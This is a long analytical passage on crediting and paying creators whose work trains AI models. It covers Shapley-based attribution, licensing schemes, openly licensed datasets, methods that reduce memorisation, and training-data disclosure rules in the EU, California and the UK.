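Even with better estimates, the leave-one-out test can give a strange answer. Suppose a model can produce a certain style only if its training data contain at least 300 pictures in that style, roughly in line with the imitation thresholds researchers have estimated for Stable Diffusion. If the data contain 1,000 such pictures, each by a different artist, removing any one leaves 999, and the model can still produce the style. By this test, none of the artists contributed to that ability.

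If a model learns a style from 1,000 pictures, removing any one of them from the training data leaves enough for the model to still produce the style, so each picture gets a contribution score of zero. Removing all 1,000 removes the style. The individual scores therefore add up to zero, even though the pictures together contributed everything.

If there had been exactly 300 pictures, the test would make the opposite mistake. Removing any one would remove the style, so each artist could claim an entire $1 fee, and the claims would total $300.

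The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids both results. It is the average amount a picture would get, over all possible orders, if the pictures were added to the training data one at a time and the whole $1 went to whichever picture made the style appear. Here the style always appears with the 300th picture, and each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the 300th, so each gets 1/1,000 of the fee, or a tenth of a cent. If the service instead paid out 10% of a 5-cent sale, an artist with one picture would need 200,000 sales to earn a dollar.

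The example is easy only because the pictures are interchangeable. In general, an exact calculation needs the result of training on every possible subset of the data, and 1,000 pictures have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. *Local Shapley* (2026) tries to reduce the work by considering only the training items that matter to a given prediction. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of items to the usual influence scores, so that near-duplicates no longer count as independent. The corrected scores matched the effect of removing groups of items much better than the usual sum did, but the paper tests them against retraining only on small classifiers.

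Equal division also depends on what counts as one contributor. Suppose one artist made 200 of the 1,000 pictures and 800 other artists made one each. If we divide the dollar by picture, the first artist gets 20 cents. If we treat the 200 pictures as a single contribution that enters the data all at once, they bring the total to 300 whenever 100 to 299 other pictures came before them. That happens in 200 of 801 equally likely positions, so the artist gets about 25 cents. The method is the same in both cases, and we can't determine mathematically which unit is fairer. Dividing by picture would also reward people for uploading many slight variations of their work.

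### Credit for a passage and credit for a style

A memorised passage has an identifiable source. If a model repeats 400 words of a Joan Didion essay, a search of the training data will find the essay, so no influence score is needed to credit her. Leave-one-out might even miss the essay. If the data contain 50 copies, the model could probably still recite it without any one of them, so each copy would score close to zero. A fair system would have to group the copies by work before measuring influence.

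A leave-one-out test can't find a source for a widely shared style. The style in the example depends on the 1,000 artists as a group, so crediting any one of them would be arbitrary. Many cases fall in between. If someone fine-tunes a model on 30 paintings by one artist, the list of training files already shows whom to credit. If a user types a living painter's name into the prompt, the service has a record of it and could pay the painter without tracing the picture.

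Some people want acknowledgement as well as money. Andrew Stellman, who expects about $9,000 from the Anthropic settlement over pirated books, asks for credit in *Hey AI, Can You Just Give Me a Hat Tip Please?* (2026). Chatbots that search the web can name their sources more easily, because the pages they retrieve become part of the prompt. But a list of those pages doesn't show which ones the model relied on, and it leaves out everything the model learned in training. An influence score covers the training data but not the prompt. In the disputes over AI discoveries, it might show that a model had learned from someone's drafts, but it would miss a hint in the prompt.

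### What payment schemes count instead

No large scheme seems to pay people according to a measured effect on outputs. The terms that organisations have announced use things that are easier to count:

| Scheme | What determines the payment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement with authors (2025) | The number of eligible books it had downloaded from pirate libraries |
| HarperCollins's licence to a technology company (2024) | The number of titles whose authors agree, at a reported $5,000 each, half of it for the author |
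| Adobe's bonus for stock contributors, linked to its Firefly image generator (first paid in 2023) | How many pictures a contributor has in Adobe's library and how often customers license them |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus (2025) | How often people visit a publisher's pages, and how often the AI cites or uses them |

Each measure can differ greatly from a work's actual influence. A flat price per title pays the same for a book that barely affected the model as for one the model can reproduce word for word. Adobe's bonus rewards pictures that customers like, which may have little to do with how much those pictures influenced Firefly. Perplexity's measure fits its purpose better because it pays for pages the system uses while answering, but it doesn't pay for training.

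Music companies have come closest to paying creators according to how much their work influenced an output. In September 2025 STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a licence that requires AI companies to use software that traces outputs back to songs. SOCAN, its Canadian counterpart, is working with Musical AI on tools for consent, attribution and reporting, and plans to add payment later, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). There seems to be no published test that compares either system's results with the effect of retraining a model without the songs in question.

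Attribution systems could easily present similarity as influence. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows people the training songs most similar to the music they have generated, and the 26 people who tried it responded very positively. The tool is a good way to discover related artists, but royalties based on it could go to a songwriter whose work happens to sound like the output and not to those the model learned from.

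The choice of attribution method could itself cause disputes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A record label and an AI company could each hire an expert, use different respectable methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same song. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a method before either side sees any results, and by testing it on a model small enough to retrain.

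Accurate tracing also wouldn't guarantee that the money reaches the people who made the work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the paper's objection that licences pay whoever owns the rights, which may be a publisher or record label. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European policy group Open Future, argues that individual licensing can't cover most of the content that models train on, because the deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. It proposes a collective payment system for the EU, tied to AI training. Such a system could raise money without tracing outputs, but someone would still have to decide how to divide it.

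## What follows for how training data are collected, cleaned and disclosed?

Novelists may object that a chatbot reproduces their sentences, or that a company used their novels, along with thousands of others, to give a model its range, even if the model copies nothing. Most of the measures open to a developer address only one of these complaints. A collective payment system would compensate authors, but models could still reproduce their books. A developer can also stop a model from reproducing a book without asking the author, paying anything or revealing that the book was in the training data.

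### Training only on text that anyone may use

A developer can avoid using work without permission by training only on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how capable a model trained this way can be. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis, computer code and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation, and sources where people seemed to have reposted others' work under an open licence. They also left out text written by other language models, because it is unsettled who may license it.

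The Common Pile was then used to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, on one and two trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The Comma model trained on one trillion tokens beat comparable models on over half the tests, and did particularly well on programming and academic knowledge. It did worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Results on one of them depend heavily on personal blogs and text about things like hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

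None of these tests measured fiction or other creative writing. The collection's books are mostly textbooks, scholarly works and books published before 1929, so Comma's fiction may have suffered much more than its scores on multiple-choice questions.

Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. It's impossible to tell from this comparison whether the amount or the kind of text made the difference. Kandpal and colleagues would struggle to match Qwen3's token count, because their two-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

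Later collections have tried to close the gap. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports better results than any other permissively licensed collection it tested, with a lead that grows with model size, but part of its text is machine-written, which Kandpal and colleagues had ruled out. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about 1% of the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1 70B. In fine-tuning, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points when a model trained on 1,431 permissively licensed articles instead of all 2,657 available. Some of that loss probably comes from having 46% fewer articles, whatever their licence.

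Training an image model on Creative Commons pictures can reduce quality only slightly. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), people rated the largest model Gokaslan and colleagues trained this way about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, although it used roughly 70 million pictures, less than 3% of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the pictures had no captions, so the team used a program to write them. Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, and there seems to be no comparable test against a 2026 generator.

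An open licence doesn't fully settle the question of consent, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who put an essay under a Creative Commons licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of language models. Many of these licences also require credit, and nobody can yet reliably trace an output to the texts behind it. Comma was trained on its smaller sources at least six times, and repetition encourages memorisation, so it could reproduce a wiki article without naming the source. That would be plagiarism and might also breach the licence, even though every document was lawful to use.

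### Letting owners opt out

In a survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 4% of the public thought companies should train on copyrighted work without asking, compared with 31% of AI practitioners. An opt-out falls short of what most of the public wants, because it lets a company use work without asking unless the owner objects.

Websites usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists the automated programs they don't want to visit. Developers often train on old copies of the web, so a site may have added its objection after the copy was made. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. They trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on the full collection and another on the reduced one.

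Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8% and the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5%. This small advantage comes from a single test. Without it, the model trained on the full collection leads by 0.3 points, so the two are best treated as equal. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text, made almost no difference. The opt-outs did reduce performance in narrower areas. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse with facts from tables and lists and at noticing subtly altered facts. Medical knowledge was also worse when the major medical sites were missing.

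The news result arises because other sites republish newspaper articles or report the same facts, so much of the content remains after a newspaper opts out. Fan and colleagues found that the share of documents containing a 50-token match with *The New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Also, only whoever runs a website can opt out, so a novelist can't use the opt-out to keep a book out of a pirate library.

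These results weaken both sides' bargaining positions. If a model does as well without a particular newspaper, its developer can't easily claim to need that newspaper, and the newspaper can't easily claim that its articles are worth a high fee.

The Swiss model Apertus shows that a developer can apply opt-outs retroactively at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes a version with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as Llama 3.1 70B. Its developers applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older copies of the web.

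### Removing repeated copies

After choosing the data, a developer removes repeated documents. This reduces memorisation and usually improves the model, but the effect depends on what counts as a repeat. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 words.

A 1,000-word article has 981 such runs. Changing one word breaks up to 20 of them, so changing five well-spaced words breaks 100. The two versions then share 89.8% of their runs, and the program keeps both. An article republished with a new headline and a few corrections could easily fall below the threshold. Reviews that quote a paragraph of a famous novel could too, which is partly why popular books remain easy to extract.

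A looser deduplication rule would remove more copies, but it would also delete documents that are only similar, such as two laws with the same standard clauses.

### Training that skips some of the words

A developer can also change what the model learns from each passage. Training normally adjusts the weights to predict every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) proposed leaving some tokens out of this calculation, so that the model still receives them as input but is never trained to predict them. If the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each missing token, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

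The program must leave out the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it chose them at random, a passage that appeared 100 times would eventually have every token included at least once. So the program decides whether to leave out each token based on the few tokens just before it, and a paragraph has nearly the same gaps wherever it appears.

Suppose a model skipped one in three tokens during training, and gives 99.9% probability to each token it memorised and 95% to each token it skipped. Skipping lowers the probability of reciting 16 tokens only from 98.41% to 75.26%, but for 256 tokens it lowers the probability from about 77% to about 1%. At the usual test length of 50 tokens, the probability is about 41%, far above the 0.1% at which Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted.

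But 95% is too high for a novel. If the model guesses skipped words no better than it guessed those in the most predictable passage of the unseen novel, about 48% per word, the probability of reproducing 50 tokens falls to about one in 200,000. The method therefore protects surprising prose much better than predictable prose.

Two studies found that models copy less of their training text if they skip some tokens during training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on public-domain books, repeating the same passages 128 times. The largest ordinary model reproduced most of the passages almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores above 0.95. The versions that skipped just 2% of tokens scored below 0.4, and did as well or better on other tasks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that skipping half the tokens reduced copying to about the level of a control,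 even in models with 70 and 405 billion weights. Copying rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had already memorised the skipped tokens in earlier, ordinary training. Apertus's developers avoided this by using the method from the start.

The original paper offers no guarantee, and a rewording or a slightly different edition can fill in some of the gaps. Still, the method is probably the best-supported way to reduce verbatim copying with little loss of ability. It doesn't help an author who objects to the use of the book, because the model still learns from up to 98% of its words.

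### Learning from a picture without learning to draw its subject

Removing duplicates or skipping tokens does not stop an image generator from learning a film character such as Batman. Leaving out every picture of Batman would work better, but the model also learns from those pictures about lighting, camera angles and how cloth hangs. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to keep this general knowledge while removing the character.

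One training method splits each caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". A detachable branch of the network learns from the first phrase, and a shared part learns from the second. After training, the developer deletes the branch. In a toy version with handwritten digits, the forbidden digits 5 to 9 came in thick and thin strokes, but the permitted digits 0 to 4 were always thin. The finished model could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training data, but could not draw a 9.

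In a larger test, the team permitted 131 dog-related categories from the standard ImageNet collection and forbade the other 869. The table shows the results for one of the two network designs. FID measures picture quality, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Forbidden object appears on request | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 56% | 6.68 |
| Trained only on permitted pictures | 0% | 8.23 |
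| Branch removed after training | 0% | 7.32 |

The method recovered 59% of the lost quality here and 85% with the other design. It also worked on a collection of about 12 million varied pictures. However, a developer has to know in advance what to forbid. Batman's mask and cape stay in the shared part because only the combination is forbidden.

This might satisfy a studio that only wanted to stop unlicensed pictures of Batman, but an artist who wanted payment would have more reason to complain than before, because the method is designed to help the model learn as much as possible from pictures whose subjects it must never show.

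### Checking the model, and what filters leave behind

Before release, a developer can test what its model memorised. Unlike outsiders, it knows the training data and can see the model's probabilities. Testing everything would take far too much computing time. A random sample takes less but can miss a great deal. If a developer tests 300 random books from a collection of 200,000 and finds none memorised, up to about 1% of the collection, or 2,000 books, could still be memorised (at 95% confidence). It would make sense to test all the most popular books as well, because models are more likely to memorise them. The developer should also repeat the tests after some fine-tuning, which can bring out books that a chatbot has been trained not to recite.

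If the tests find a problem, the easiest response is a filter that blocks outputs matching known texts. A filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row would miss a copy with one changed word in every 49. Training a chatbot to refuse to reproduce these texts leaves similar gaps, as Ahmed and colleagues found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) offers a stricter limit. It runs the main model alongside a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far the main model's probabilities can move from the safe model's at each token. The limit is a budget measured in bits. Suppose a paragraph from a novel carries 200 bits of surprise for the safe model, and the budget for the whole answer is 20 bits on average. The main model can then produce that paragraph at most about 10% of the time, even if it has memorised the text perfectly. A smaller budget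 lowers this further but makes the answers more like those of the safe model, which has only 1.8 billion weights. The limit would not stop the main model from reproducing a famous quotation that the safe model has also learned.

Filters and budgets leave the memorised text in the weights. They may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own machines, but not for one that publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. They also wouldn't satisfy a court that agreed with the Munich judges that memorised text inside a model is itself a copy.

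Removing the text from a finished model is harder. Researchers who deleted the weights that seemed responsible for copied images in Stable Diffusion could still recover the images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues note that removing many concepts can damage a model's other knowledge, because the same neurons often serve several purposes. On current evidence, preventing memorisation during training is much safer than trying to undo it.

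### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, for which the European Commission has provided a template. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

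The act also requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Most can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must comply in some other way. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to respect robots.txt, avoid piracy sites, reduce the risk of infringing outputs and accept complaints. It is unusual in covering both how companies get works and what models produce. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

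The best evidence on the summaries comes from a research group in Dublin. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries by early December 2026 and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The group has graded 64 of them. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
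| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The grades reflect the group's reading of the law, and the group campaigns for more disclosure. But its specific complaints are easy to check. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) found that most companies say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without saying which of its many dated versions. Under the template, companies should name the sites they crawled, but none had. Some hadn't named their crawlers either, and website owners need those names to block them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still had none in December.

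Enforcement may be having some effect. In early August the group could find only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December there were others from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, and some of the questions concern copyright and missing summaries, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. The Office doesn't seem to have fined anyone yet.

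The companies with the best grades also take the least legal risk by being open. A developer that trained on openly licensed text loses little by publishing a list of its sources, while one that trained on pirated books would give evidence to people who might sue. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints have already forced the removal of one published dataset, the Pile, which included Books3. A disclosure law changes these incentives only if a company risks more by publishing a vague summary than an honest one.

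### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026, to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics on which developers must publish information, including the sources or owners of the data, whether any of it is copyrighted, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when it was collected. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that the law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

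OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline, according to the legal news site Mondaq. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings as broad and general. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and machine-written data, and says it began collecting around 2018. An illustrator would learn almost nothing from this about whether a particular drawing was used.

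xAI has published a summary but is also suing to stop the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect. California replies that these are ordinary facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't named a trade secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

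xAI's worry about rivals is more reasonable than its critics sometimes allow, but a company could answer an illustrator's question without publishing a list. It could let people submit a work they own and tell them whether it was in the training data. The technology exists, since OLMoTrace already searches training data for matching text, and image search by SSCD features works in a similar way. The company would have to limit each person to their own works, because a rival could otherwise reconstruct the list by asking about millions of pages. Neither California nor the EU requires anything like this.

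### The UK has no duty yet

British law doesn't require AI developers to say what they trained on. In 2024 the government proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, together with some transparency rules. The consultation received 11,520 responses, and most rejected the plan. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, says the government no longer prefers this approach and won't change copyright law until it is confident the changes will work. The government promises to develop best practice on disclosure with industry, which might inform a later law. A House of Lords report published days earlier had called for mandatory transparency and for licensing to come first.

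Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It passed 10,000 signatures in August. The government replied that it was still considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. In October the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister, asked when the promised review would appear and which minister and department were now responsible for the subject.
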